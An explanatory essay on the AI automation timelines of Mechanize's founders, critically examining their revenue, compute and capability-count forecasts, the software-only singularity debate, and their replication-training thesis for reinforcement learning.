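# The Mechanize founders' AI timelines and the replication training thesis

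## What the founders aim for and when they expect it

Mechanize is a San Francisco company whose founders, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, set out in April 2025 to automate all human work. They had previously spent years forecasting when that might become possible. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies what drives AI progress, in 2022. Erdil and Barnett were researchers there, and Barnett had left before Mechanize launched, according to Fortune. Less than a month before the launch, Epoch announced a paper, with Erdil as first author, on a model of automation built around computing power (Grilo, 2025, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*).

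The founders' timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated milestone) are therefore unusually well documented. They are also long by the standards of people who build AI. In the month the company launched, Erdil predicted that automating remote work alone would take about two decades. Some people who followed Epoch did not welcome the move from forecasting automation to hastening it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor on X.

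Mechanize builds reinforcement learning (RL) environments and sells them to the leading AI labs. In RL, a model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score. An RL environment is a simulated workplace with tasks, tools and an automatic grader. A lab has its model build a new feature, reorganize a codebase or debug an application in the environment, and uses the grade as the reward. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents to fully automate* lists email inboxes, the chat program Slack, code editors and browsers as parts of these environments. Besiroglu compared the work to making "a very boring video game". Mechanize trains no models itself and plans no consumer product. Its investors include Patrick Collison, Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews are the source of several of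 the dates below.

Mechanize began with software engineering but describes its ultimate aim as "the automation of all valuable work in the economy". PYMNTS reported in *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for 'Automation of All Work'* that Besiroglu promised "the full automation of all work" at the launch, with white-collar work first and robotics later.

At its founding, Mechanize also bet that the value of AI lies in ordinary labor, not in "geniuses in a data center". The image comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI lab Anthropic, who expects AI to act like a country of brilliant scientists. Erdil and Barnett both rejected this view in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a debate that Epoch released in March 2025. Barnett pointed out that biological researchers earn only a small share of the economy's total income, so most of the gain from AI should come from extracting resources, manufacturing,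 organizing and routine maintenance. The usual reply is that wages understate the worth of research, because its benefits spill over to people who never pay for it. Barnett answered that a lab could not collect revenue on those spillovers and so would not devote most of its computing power to them. Erdil doubted that the spillovers were so large. Barnett's point is a good one about what AI companies will sell, but it is less decisive about growth, since a small amount of very productive research could matter a great deal even if nobody profited much from it.

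### The milestones

In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an April 2025 episode of his podcast, Patel asked when to expect a drop-in remote worker, meaning an AI that can replace a person in a remote job without anyone redesigning the job. Besiroglu said the answer depended on whether the AI had to do "literally everything" that people can do remotely or only "most things". He and Erdil then gave dates only for "literally everything". An AI that does "most things" could come much sooner, because a few difficult tasks are enough to delay one that does everything.

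That stricter milestone is the full automation of remote work, when AI can do everything that people now do in jobs they perform entirely at a computer. The definition has varied. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023, Habryka asked Erdil and two other forecasters when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. In the Epoch debate, Erdil spoke of any job that a person could in principle do remotely, whether or not anyone does, which includes more jobs and allows no 1% exception. Both versions concern what AI is able to do, and employers might take years longer to use it.

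Mechanize's stated aim, the full automation of labor, also includes physical work. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) cites an estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, so more than half of the wage bill would remain even if all remote work were automated. As a test of physical automation, Barnett suggested whether a robot could assemble IKEA furniture, which most people can do but ordinary factory robots cannot.

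Growth forecasts are about AI's effect on the economy. Erdil and Barnett asked when US or world output would grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years running, a pace at which an economy doubles in about 14 years. They also discussed 30% a year, at which it doubles in under three. These forecasts also depend on whether capable AI would speed up growth that much. Barnett was only 70 to 80% sure that an AI as good as people at everything, and not too expensive to run, would bring 30% growth. So his median was 10 to 15 years, or perhaps less, for the necessary capabilities, but 20 years or slightly more for the growth itself.

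The gap exists because capable AI might not lead promptly to 30% growth. If the probability that it does is 0.8, the chance of such growth reaches 50% only when the chance that the AI has arrived is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63%. If the probability is 0.7, the required chance is about 71%. Both levels come some years after the median date for the AI.

### The dates

The founders gave their best-known ranges to The New York Times in June 2025, for a profile that also ran in Malaysia as The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025). Erdil's most recent figure is from November 2026, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), which brought him together with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence much sooner. For forecasts stated as a number of years, the calendar years in the table are calculated by adding that number to the year of the statement.

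| Stated | Who | Milestone | Forecast | Calendar year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Erdil | AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 40 years | 2063 | Habryka |
| Mar 2025 | Erdil | AI able to do any job that could be remote | About 30 years | 2055 | Erdil and Barnett |
| Mar 2025 | Erdil | Growth above 5% a year | About 35 years | 2060 | Erdil and Barnett |
| Mar 2025 | Barnett | Growth above 5% a year | 10 to 15 years | 2035 to 2040 | Erdil and Barnett |
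| Mar 2025 | Barnett | Growth above 30% a year | 20 years or slightly more | 2045 or later | Erdil and Barnett |
| Apr 2025 | Erdil | Literally all remote work | Around 2045 | 2045 | Patel |
| Apr 2025 | Besiroglu | Literally all remote work | Five years or 20% sooner than Erdil | 2040 or 2041 | Patel |
| Apr 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 20 years, with a 30% chance within 10 | 2045 | Erdil |
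| Jun 2025 | Barnett | Any computer-based job | 10 to 20 years | 2035 to 2045 | The Decoder |
| Jun 2025 | Besiroglu and Erdil | Any computer-based job | 20 to 30 years | 2045 to 2055 | The Decoder |
| Nov 2026 | Erdil | "Full automation" | 2040 | 2040 | Patel |

The title of the April 2025 episode is misleading. It puts AGI (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) 30 years away. Erdil actually gave a date for the automation of all remote work, and that date was 2045, 20 years away. The error began in the conversation, when Patel, soon after hearing the date, asked why full automation of remote work would take "another 30" years and Erdil answered without correcting the number. Barnett was not a guest, so the episode doesn't show what he thought.

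Besiroglu called himself "a little bit more bullish" than Erdil. Taking five years off 2045 gives 2040, and taking 20% off a 20-year wait gives 2041. Two months later, though, he shared Erdil's range of 20 to 30 years, which starts no earlier than 2045. The two men may have given The New York Times a rounded joint answer, or they may have had a bigger milestone in mind. The Decoder applies the ranges to computer-based jobs, while the company's aim also covers physical work. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a 2026 comparison of forecasters, names Besiroglu as an exception among researchers, who mostly shortened their timelines between 2023 and 2025.

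### Barnett against Erdil

Barnett is the most bullish of the three. He told Erdil that he was usually at or near the aggressive end of Epoch's internal forecasting exercises, with Erdil at the conservative end. Erdil expected 5% growth to take two to three times as long as Barnett did. Barnett guessed that a gap of similar size separated him from Amodei, the head of a leading lab, who was more bullish still.

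Both expect the economic gains to come from ordinary work, and both think the hard part is agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it as things change. Barnett gave some of the evidence for caution. He had been trying to get Operator, an AI agent that uses a web browser, to do routine chores, but it kept getting stuck in loops on pages where he thought a language model could have told him which button to press.

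Much of the disagreement between Erdil and Barnett seems to come from their starting points. Before he knew much about AI, Erdil might have put 30% growth 200 years away, while Barnett's early guess was the late 21st century. Barnett suggested that they may have begun with different priors and then revised them in much the same way.

He also asked why a forecaster whose every revision makes the forecast shorter doesn't "update all the way" at once, since anyone who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. Erdil replied that he had not revised his view often enough to suspect a bias, and that Kokotajlo's very short timelines still looked wrong to him. That answer was reasonable in March 2025, but it is harder to defend now because every median forecast for automation Erdil has stated since is earlier than the one he gave Barnett.

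### How Erdil's median moved

Erdil gave two reasons for first shortening his timeline, from 40 years in 2023 to about 30 in March 2025. One was that AI had improved at mathematics faster than he had predicted. He had thought that a model able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, might take about twice as long as it now seemed to need. The other was that the leading labs' revenue had grown faster than he had expected. In 2023 he had expected them to earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in about ten years, but by 2025 he thought 2028 or 2029 more likely. OpenAI was on course for about $12 billion in 2025, roughly three times its 2024 revenue, and its own forecast of $100 billion by 2029 no longer looked implausible to him.

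He gave revenue far more weight than mathematics because he considered it a more objective measure and directly relevant to economic impact, whereas few people earn their living by proving theorems. By that reasoning, a famous proof should shift his forecast dates less than a few more years of tripling revenue.

The second step is harder to explain. Epoch released the debate on 28 March 2025, and by 26 April Erdil's written median for remote work was about 20 years. He did not explain the ten-year drop, and the small differences in wording between the two milestones cannot account for it. The essay deserves more weight because Erdil derived its estimate from revenue and computing power (discussed in the next section), while his figure in the debate was a spoken "maybe 30 years". But a median that can differ by a decade within a month is imprecise, so gaps of a few years between the founders'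 estimates mean little.

In November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Patel's summary of the episode doesn't specify whether this means remote work or all labor. If it means remote work, his median has moved five years earlier since April 2025, and if it includes physical work, it has moved by more. Erdil also expected that during 2027 AIs would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In the April 2025 episode Besiroglu had said he would revise his views substantially if an AI finished an arbitrary new Steam game. Barnett and Besiroglu appear to have published no dates newer than those of June 2025.

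Erdil now also thinks a sudden acceleration in AI progress is more likely than he did before. He gives around a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance to a related but not identical event, in which algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold within a decade with little growth in computing hardware.

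If an explosion before 2029 would bring full automation well before 2040, Erdil's 20% chance of one supplies 20 of the 50 percentage points that make 2040 his median. The other 30 must come from the 80% of cases without an early explosion, which puts the chance of full automation by 2040 in those cases at 30 / 80, or about 38%. So if 2029 arrives without an explosion, his numbers imply a median later than 2040.

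## Why they expect full automation to take decades

In April 2025, Erdil's median estimate was 20 years, based on two calculations, one from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue and one from the falling price of computing power. Both extend existing trends, so both would fail if AI suddenly began to speed up its own development, which Erdil thought unlikely. Besiroglu makes a rougher argument from the abilities AI still lacks.

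### Counting capabilities

On Patel's podcast, Besiroglu divided the previous decade of AI into a few big advances. AI systems mastered complex games such as Go and Dota between about 2015 and 2020, then learned to use language fluently, and then became capable of abstract reasoning and coding. That is roughly one advance every three years. Over the same period, the computing power used to train the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so each advance took about three.

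Besiroglu then listed what an AI might still need for remote work: coherence over very long tasks, agency, and the ability to understand images and sound as fully as a person does. If those are three separate advances, the last would arrive in about nine years at the old pace. But that pace depended on extremely fast growth in computing power, and three more advances would require another nine orders of magnitude. He thought computing power could grow by perhaps three or four orders of magnitude, enough for one more advance, before data centers, chip factories and power plants absorbed a sizable share of world output.

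The result depends heavily on what counts as an advance and how many resources each one takes. Patel pointed out that turning a language model into a competent chatbot took only about 1% more computing power, that training models to reason also took little, and that agency might be the same. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight, because a lab that attempted it in 2015 would first have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text and much faster ways of running models. His answer is fair, but it also weakens his count, because the groundwork for one ability may serve the next one too.

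On a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that Anthropic's Mythos took a little over three orders of magnitude more computing power to train than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. By Besiroglu's rule, that increase should have produced one advance, but Mythos gained reasoning, coding and a good deal of agency. For example, it can send out copies of itself to study a large codebase and then add a feature to it. Greenblatt credits most of the progress to better algorithms and data, which a count of raw computing power leaves out.

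Besiroglu's list of missing abilities could also be too short. Erdil told Patel that people tend to mistake one visible task for a whole job. Travel agents book flights, but this takes up little of their time, so an AI that books flights would not replace them.

### Extrapolating revenue

No benchmark measures how close AI is to automating remote work, so Erdil looked for a trend in revenue instead. He first estimated the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and 46% of wages go to jobs people can do from home, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil cut this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

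Erdil then asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. He chose Nvidia because it reports every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI labs. If its revenue kept growing exponentially, it would get there in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had risen by a steady amount, about $20 billion each quarter. At that rate, $80 billion a year, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which he considered far too pessimistic. He settled on a path in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

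Seven doublings would raise $150 billion, roughly Nvidia's annualized revenue at the time, to $19.2 trillion. At one doubling a year, that would take seven years. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, the second would take 1.4 years, the third 2 years and the seventh 8.5 years, for a total of 26. Erdil's curve takes about 20 years, which fits the same pattern if the first doubling takes around nine months.

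| Fall in the growth rate at each doubling | Time for seven doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% (linear growth) | 127 years |

Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% was not essential, because any slowdown at all would lead to a forecast of several decades. The table shows that this is wrong. A 10% slowdown adds only about three years, and reaching two decades requires a slowdown of about 25%.

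Erdil based his case for a large slowdown on the flattening of Nvidia's growth and the history of the internet. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice more since 2000. That slowdown was much sharper than the one he assumed for AI, which makes his assumption look moderate, but one precedent is not enough evidence to choose between a timeline of 15 years and one of 26.

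A commenter on Sharmake's repost of the essay objected that Nvidia's revenue measures the resources going into AI, while automation should be measured by AI's output. The objection is sound, but using AI companies' sales instead would not change the dates much. Erdil put those sales in the low tens of billions of dollars. Growing from $20 billion to $20 trillion would take ten years if sales doubled annually and a little over six if they tripled.

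The threshold itself is a bigger problem. Erdil assumed that AI companies would collect about as much as the workers they replaced had earned. If competition pushed the price of AI work down towards the cost of running the chips, AI could do every remote job while the companies earned much less than $20 trillion. High revenue doesn't prove automation either, since people spend trillions on oil, as Erdil remarked to Patel.

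### Matching the world's brains

In his other calculation, Erdil estimated when there will be enough computing power to run all the AI workers. He assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the present rate, so that in 20 years a dollar would buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Spending $10 trillion a year, which he called generous, would then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or roughly 10²⁶ per second. He estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which makes about 10²⁵ for all eight billion people. Data centers in 2045 would therefore have around ten times the computing power of humanity. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-center chips combined could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, or about 1/2,000 of humanity's total.

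The comparison makes sense only if an AI worker needs about as much computing power as a person does. Computers usually need far less for the tasks they can do. Erdil expects otherwise because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard is often easy for computers, and vice versa. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

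Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, traced the pattern to evolution. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while the connections in a brain would fill about 100 terabytes, so genes can specify a brain's design and how it learns, but not what it knows. Natural selection had time to perfect that design for skills that are both very old and vital to survival, such as seeing and moving, but not for recent ones such as chess and mathematics. People also vary widely at these newer skills, which makes the skills look difficult, whereas nearly everyone can walk across a room.

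On this account, computers have a huge advantage over the brain at tasks it is badly designed for, and little advantage at tasks it is well designed for. This fits Erdil's figures from April 2025, which had computers billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the work done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that researches questions online. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI moved on to the remaining tasks, until AI workers were no faster or cheaper to run than brains.

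He added that AI was earning only about $10,000 a year for each H100, an Nvidia chip with roughly the processing power of a brain. That is close to world output per person, and AI's earnings per chip had not risen since ChatGPT appeared. This is weak evidence, since competition can keep the price of AI work low however useful the work is.

The brain estimate is also very uncertain. In a 2024 essay, Erdil multiplied 100 trillion synapses by 1 to 100 firings a second, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. If computing gets ten times cheaper about every eight years, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by about eight years.

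Erdil also compared AI with every brain on Earth, although his argument requires matching only the people who do remote work. If there were a billion of them, AI would need only an eighth as much computing power. According to Epoch AI, the futurist Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in 1999. Kurzweil assumed 10¹⁶ operations per second for a brain, ten times Erdil's figure, and still predicted human-level AI by 2029. His date is earlier partly because he was predicting when such an AI would first exist, and running one takes far less computing power than running enough copies to do the world's office work.

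According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considers Moravec's paradox neither true nor useful, and thinks it reflects what AI researchers value more than any fact about tasks. His criticism undercuts one of Erdil's arguments for a long timeline, but it doesn't support a shorter one, and Narayanan is also skeptical that superintelligence is imminent.

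In 2024 Erdil used the paradox to predict which work AI would automate first, and his list included software engineering and the abstract reasoning in AI research. If AI can take over AI research early, it might speed up the automation of everything else, which would count against his view that full automation will take decades.

### Could AI research run away on its own?

A software-only singularity is a runaway speed-up in AI progress in which AIs improve AI software with little growth in hardware. Better software lets a lab run more and smarter AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. Many forecasts of full automation within a few years depend on this loop.

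All three founders doubt it. Erdil and Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research takes much more than reasoning. They judged that only six of 14 tasks done by medical scientists required abstract reasoning alone. But medical scientists handle tissue samples and toxic materials, while AI researchers work mostly at computers, so the example is weak evidence about AI research.

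Erdil told Patel that real research involves large codebases and vague instructions, whereas tests of AI research skill use compact problems with a clear score. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt responded to this kind of doubt by arguing that AI research suits automated training unusually well. A lab can have a model train many small AIs, measure how good they are and reward the model accordingly, he said. He conceded that AIs might struggle most with decisions about the largest experiments, which a lab can run only a few times.

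The founders' main objection is that such experiments need computing power, however clever the researchers are. Erdil added that many important improvements in AI software work only at large scale, so small tests would not reveal them. Besiroglu noted that most innovations come from labs with many chips and few from universities. Computing power for experiments and software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year in AI, faster than in other software fields. This does not prove that computing power caused the progress, because rich labs also hire the best researchers. Patel pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with fewer chips. Erdil answered that a shortage of either talent or computing power can hold a lab back.

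Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for the speed of progress, with equal weight on computing power K and research labor L, is:

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, so with K fixed at 1 the speed cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ). Erdil and Barnett cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. With that estimate, ρ is about −0.4, and the speed can reach at most about six times today's, even with unlimited AI researchers.

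Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that a figure from factories applies. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips, so experiments are not a fixed input. Software progress also did not slow down over the past decade, even though experiments close in size to the largest models became scarcer as those models outgrew the supply of chips. This counts against the objection that only experiments of that size matter. Forethought's preferred range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, which implies a ceiling of 32 times today's speed at the low end and no ceiling at 0.

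In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly at AI labs. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gave σ = 2.58, which means labor can easily replace computing power. When they instead counted experiments near the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, which means labor cannot replace computing power at all. They had only 27 data points and assumed that every lab used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Their results neither confirm nor refute the founders' objection.

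Greenblatt objects that Erdil's model leaves out AIs much faster and smarter than any person. If everyone's brain ran 50 times slower and the cleverest person alive were only as clever as today's median, technology would surely advance much more slowly. So AIs that exceed the best researchers by a similar margin ought to speed it up. Erdil could answer that a shortage of good thinking can cripple research even if a surplus adds little. But then today's labs would have to be very near the point where more thinking stops helping, and there is no obvious reason they would be. The manufacturing estimates cannot settle this, because they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one.

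Erdil put the chance of a tenfold speed-up at 10%, counting even one that lasted only a few months, provided that the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled in that time. He called his own arguments "not very strong" and thought a singularity about as likely as not if they failed. For the total to be 10%, the arguments must have about a 20% chance of failing and an 80% chance of being right, which is high for arguments he did not consider strong. Forethought gave a 10 to 40% chance to a somewhat different event, a 100,000-fold gain in effective training power within a year on existing hardware.

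### Explosive growth after broad automation

The founders expect an explosion that involves the whole economy. Besiroglu told Patel that talk of an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, finance and cities. Epoch AI's essay estimates that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US labor productivity since 1988, while investment in equipment and buildings accounts for about half.

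Human labor limits growth today because machines cannot fully replace it and the population grows slowly. Once AI can do most jobs, the workforce can grow as fast as companies can build chips and power plants. The extra output pays for more of both, as well as more experiments and data. The founders doubt that this feedback loop would work in software alone, but they expect it to work here because every input grows together.

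Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the model of automation that Erdil worked on before Mechanize, describes an economy that invests in computing power and better algorithms, uses them to automate more tasks, and reinvests part of the output. It assumes that any task becomes automatable with enough computing power and innovation, and that AI can replace people without robots. Under those assumptions, the world could have enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades.

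In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that growth in the model could exceed 20% a year once AI was able to do just 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% required AI to be able to do 50 to 70% of tasks. The model's default settings predicted 23% growth in 2027, which they thought extremely unlikely, so they did not take its dates literally. When they added cautious investors, companies that capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who cannot move to new jobs, growth still reached 12% by the time AI could do 40% of tasks.

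These results support the founders' view of growth but fit less well with Erdil's timeline. He argued that an economic boom would not bring full automation much closer, because it could begin only after AI had automated much of the economy. In the model, the boom starts well before the economy is halfway to full automation. At 12% a year an economy doubles in about six years, so the world would have far more to spend on computing power while AI was still unable to do most tasks.

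## Replication training and its place in the forecast

In June 2025, two months after Erdil estimated that the automation of remote work was 20 years away, the founders predicted a very fast change in how labs train AI. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expected reinforcement learning to grow until it used as much computing power as pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By their figures, that meant a thousandfold increase. They thought the extra training tasks would come largely from replication training, in which a model must reproduce the behavior of existing software from a detailed specification.

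Before GPT-3, labs got the best results on a task by pretraining a model on general text and then fine-tuning it on examples of that task. GPT-3 often beat these fine-tuned models with only a few examples in its prompt, and OpenAI achieved this mainly by scaling up. The founders think RL is still at the earlier stage. Labs train a model on a narrow set of tasks, and its performance drops quickly outside them.

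In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) attributed the narrow skills of models trained with reinforcement learning to the data, not the algorithms. A model trained in a few environments can score well by learning their quirks, but one trained in thousands of different environments does better by learning skills that work in all of them. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) cited AlphaGo Zero, which took more computing power to train than GPT-3 but could only play Go. The example shows that computing power alone doesn't produce breadth, but it leaves open whether varied reinforcement learning would, since GPT-3 got its breadth from text.

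### How a replication task works

Each task has a specification and a reference implementation, a working program whose behavior the model has to match. The founders suggested starting with command-line tools for obscure encryption methods. For such a tool, the model would read a specification of the cipher, the options and the error messages, then write its own version. The grader can then run both programs on the same files and keys and compare the outputs byte by byte.

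Encryption suits this method because one wrong step scrambles the output, so a program that is only roughly right fails. The model must follow long instructions exactly, catch its own mistakes and keep going through work that might take a person a month. Nobody has to write out the correct outputs, because the original program produces them for any input. Software is also plentiful online, and the founders hoped it could supply RL tasks much as books and web pages had supplied text for pretraining.

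They admitted that thorough tests take a lot of engineering, and that programmers rarely copy software exactly except when they move it to a new system or rewrite an old one. Difficulty is a further problem, because common RL methods learn from differences between attempts. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek described a method in which the model answers each question 16 times. An answer with reward r then receives the score:

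advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers that score above the average more likely. If all 16 answers fail, none is above the average and the model learns nothing. A model's first attempts at an exact copy of a 10,000-line program would nearly always fail, so a lab would have to begin with small tools or give partial credit. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026, and several said that at least 2 to 3% of attempts at a task should succeed.

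### How much work the models would need

The founders measured the amount of training material by task-time, the time people would need to do the tasks. They believed that DeepSeek-R1 had trained on 600,000 math problems, and they allowed five minutes for each:

600,000 × 5 minutes = 50,000 hours ≈ 5.7 years

The founders estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used 6 × 10²³ operations. Matching the pretraining budgets of the leading labs would take about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. If task-time grew in proportion, it would reach about 6,000 years, and the founders gave 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

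Both of their starting figures were too high. The 600,000 items were worked solutions that DeepSeek used for fine-tuning, not RL problems. An expanded version of DeepSeek's paper lists about 80,000 reasoning problems for RL, plus 66,000 general prompts. The paper is not quite consistent, though. It also reports that R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained with RL alone, took 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 questions.

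The computing figure came from an estimate Erdil made for Epoch AI in early 2025. DeepSeek had not yet published its settings, so he assumed 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each, and warned that this was his biggest source of uncertainty. The real numbers were 32 questions and 16 answers. R1-Zero's training took 101,000 GPU-hours, about 4% of the pretraining total, which suggests roughly 10²³ operations if the chips ran equally efficiently in both stages.

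| | Founders' figures | DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 600,000 | 80,000 to 208,000 |
| Task-time at five minutes each | 5.7 years | 0.8 to 2 years |
| Computing power for RL | 6 × 10²³ | About 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Increase needed to reach 6 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 times | About 5,300 times |
| Task-time needed | About 6,000 years | About 4,000 to 10,000 years |

The two errors nearly cancel, so the founders' estimate changes little. It still assumes that labs will keep the same number of attempts per task and passes through the data. A lab that let its model try each task 64 times instead of 16 would need only a quarter as much task-time. The five-minute figure is also a guess, and the ratio of computing power to human time may be different for a month of programming than for a short math problem.

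The founders also compared 10,000 years of task-time with the effort behind Windows Server 2008, Grand Theft Auto V and Red Hat Linux 7.1. This comparison mixes two kinds of year, because their task-time years have 8,760 round-the-clock hours, while estimates of software projects count working years. Wheeler (2001), in *More Than a Gigabuck*, put Red Hat Linux 7.1 at about 8,000 person-years and priced each one at a programmer's annual salary plus overhead. *What takes longer to build, Windows or the Great Pyramid?* also measures Windows by its staff, counting 4,400 developers and testers on the 2003 server version. At 2,000 working hours a year, 6,000 round-the-clock years are about 26,000 working years, and 10,000 are about 44,000. The training run would need three to six times the work that went into Red Hat Linux.

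That hardly changes a rough estimate, but it does affect the cost of making tasks. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a 2025 post, Greenblatt suggested that an AI company could reasonably spend $1 billion on RL environments, enough for a million at $1,000 each. If each environment held one working day of human work, 6,000 years of round-the-clock work would cost $6–7 billion. Existing software is an attractive source of tasks because it might be far cheaper.

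### Why the forecast stays long

The founders doubted that replication training would be the last paradigm before the full automation of labor. They thought it could produce AIs that complete very complex software projects from a precise design, but that these AIs would not necessarily be competent at management or at planning outside software. Of the missing capabilities Besiroglu listed, replication training would mainly supply coherence over long tasks.

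Their May 2025 essay on software engineering describes the work that would be left for engineers. They expected AI to write the vast majority of code soon, but pointed out that compilers already generate nearly all machine code and that programming jobs have grown anyway. Engineers would spend more of their time deciding what to build, planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams. It is hard to train AI to do this work because the results are hard to grade. Tests can show that a change works, but it is hard to test whether the code will be easy to maintain, whether an early decision will cause trouble later, or whether the AI has understood a customer who is unsure what they want.

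Replication training avoids this difficulty instead of solving it, because every task comes with a finished design. Someone has already made the decisions that the founders expect people to keep making.

An AI that could make those decisions too would be able to do nearly anything a person does at a computer. Erdil and colleagues therefore thought that software engineering could be among the first office jobs that AI begins to take over and among the last it takes over completely. The paradox depends on a strict definition of the job. If AI took over 90% of engineers' present tasks, it would affect wages and AI research long before the profession disappeared.

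The rapid growth in computing power for RL is also a one-time catch-up with pretraining. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used ten times as much computing power for reasoning training as o1, released four months earlier. A lab can keep up that pace while RL is a small part of the total computing power it uses for training. Once RL uses about as much as the largest training runs, it can grow only as fast as they do, which was about fourfold a year. A thousandfold increase takes one year at tenfold every four months, but five years at fourfold a year.

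A burst of progress from RL is thus compatible with a median forecast of 20 years, but doesn't support it. If the burst produced AIs that could do most AI research, the slower growth in computing power afterwards might not matter much. The long forecast therefore also depends on the founders' separate doubts about a software-only singularity.

### Does RL generalize?

DeepSeek's results fit the founders' diagnosis, because performance rose most on tasks with more training data, even between two kinds of programming. R1 scored 80% on a hard high-school math contest, against 39% for V3, the lab's earlier model built on the same base. The rating in programming contests rose from 1,134 for V3 to 2,029 for R1. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, the score rose only from 42% to 49%, which DeepSeek attributed to having very little RL data for engineering.

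The philosopher Toby Ord expects this narrowness to persist. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compared how much a model can learn from each token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, every token provides information, up to 16 bits early on and about 3 bits later. In RL with a pass-or-fail grade, the model gets at most one bit per attempt, which may run to 10,000 tokens, or a million on long tasks. By his estimate, RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information for the same computing power. He suspects that RL makes models very good at what labs train them on but adds little elsewhere, as with DeepMind's Atari-playing systems, for which training on one game usually impeded learning another.

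Ord called these figures upper limits. He added that knowing whether a task succeeded may be more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment online. Replication tasks can also return more than one bit, since a program might pass 700 tests out of 1,000, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from partial credit. His argument makes RL look inefficient, but it doesn't refute the founders. They agree that RL on a few tasks produces narrow skill, but claim that training on thousands of varied environments would produce broader skill. The Atari results are evidence against that claim, but they come from systems that weren't pretrained on text.

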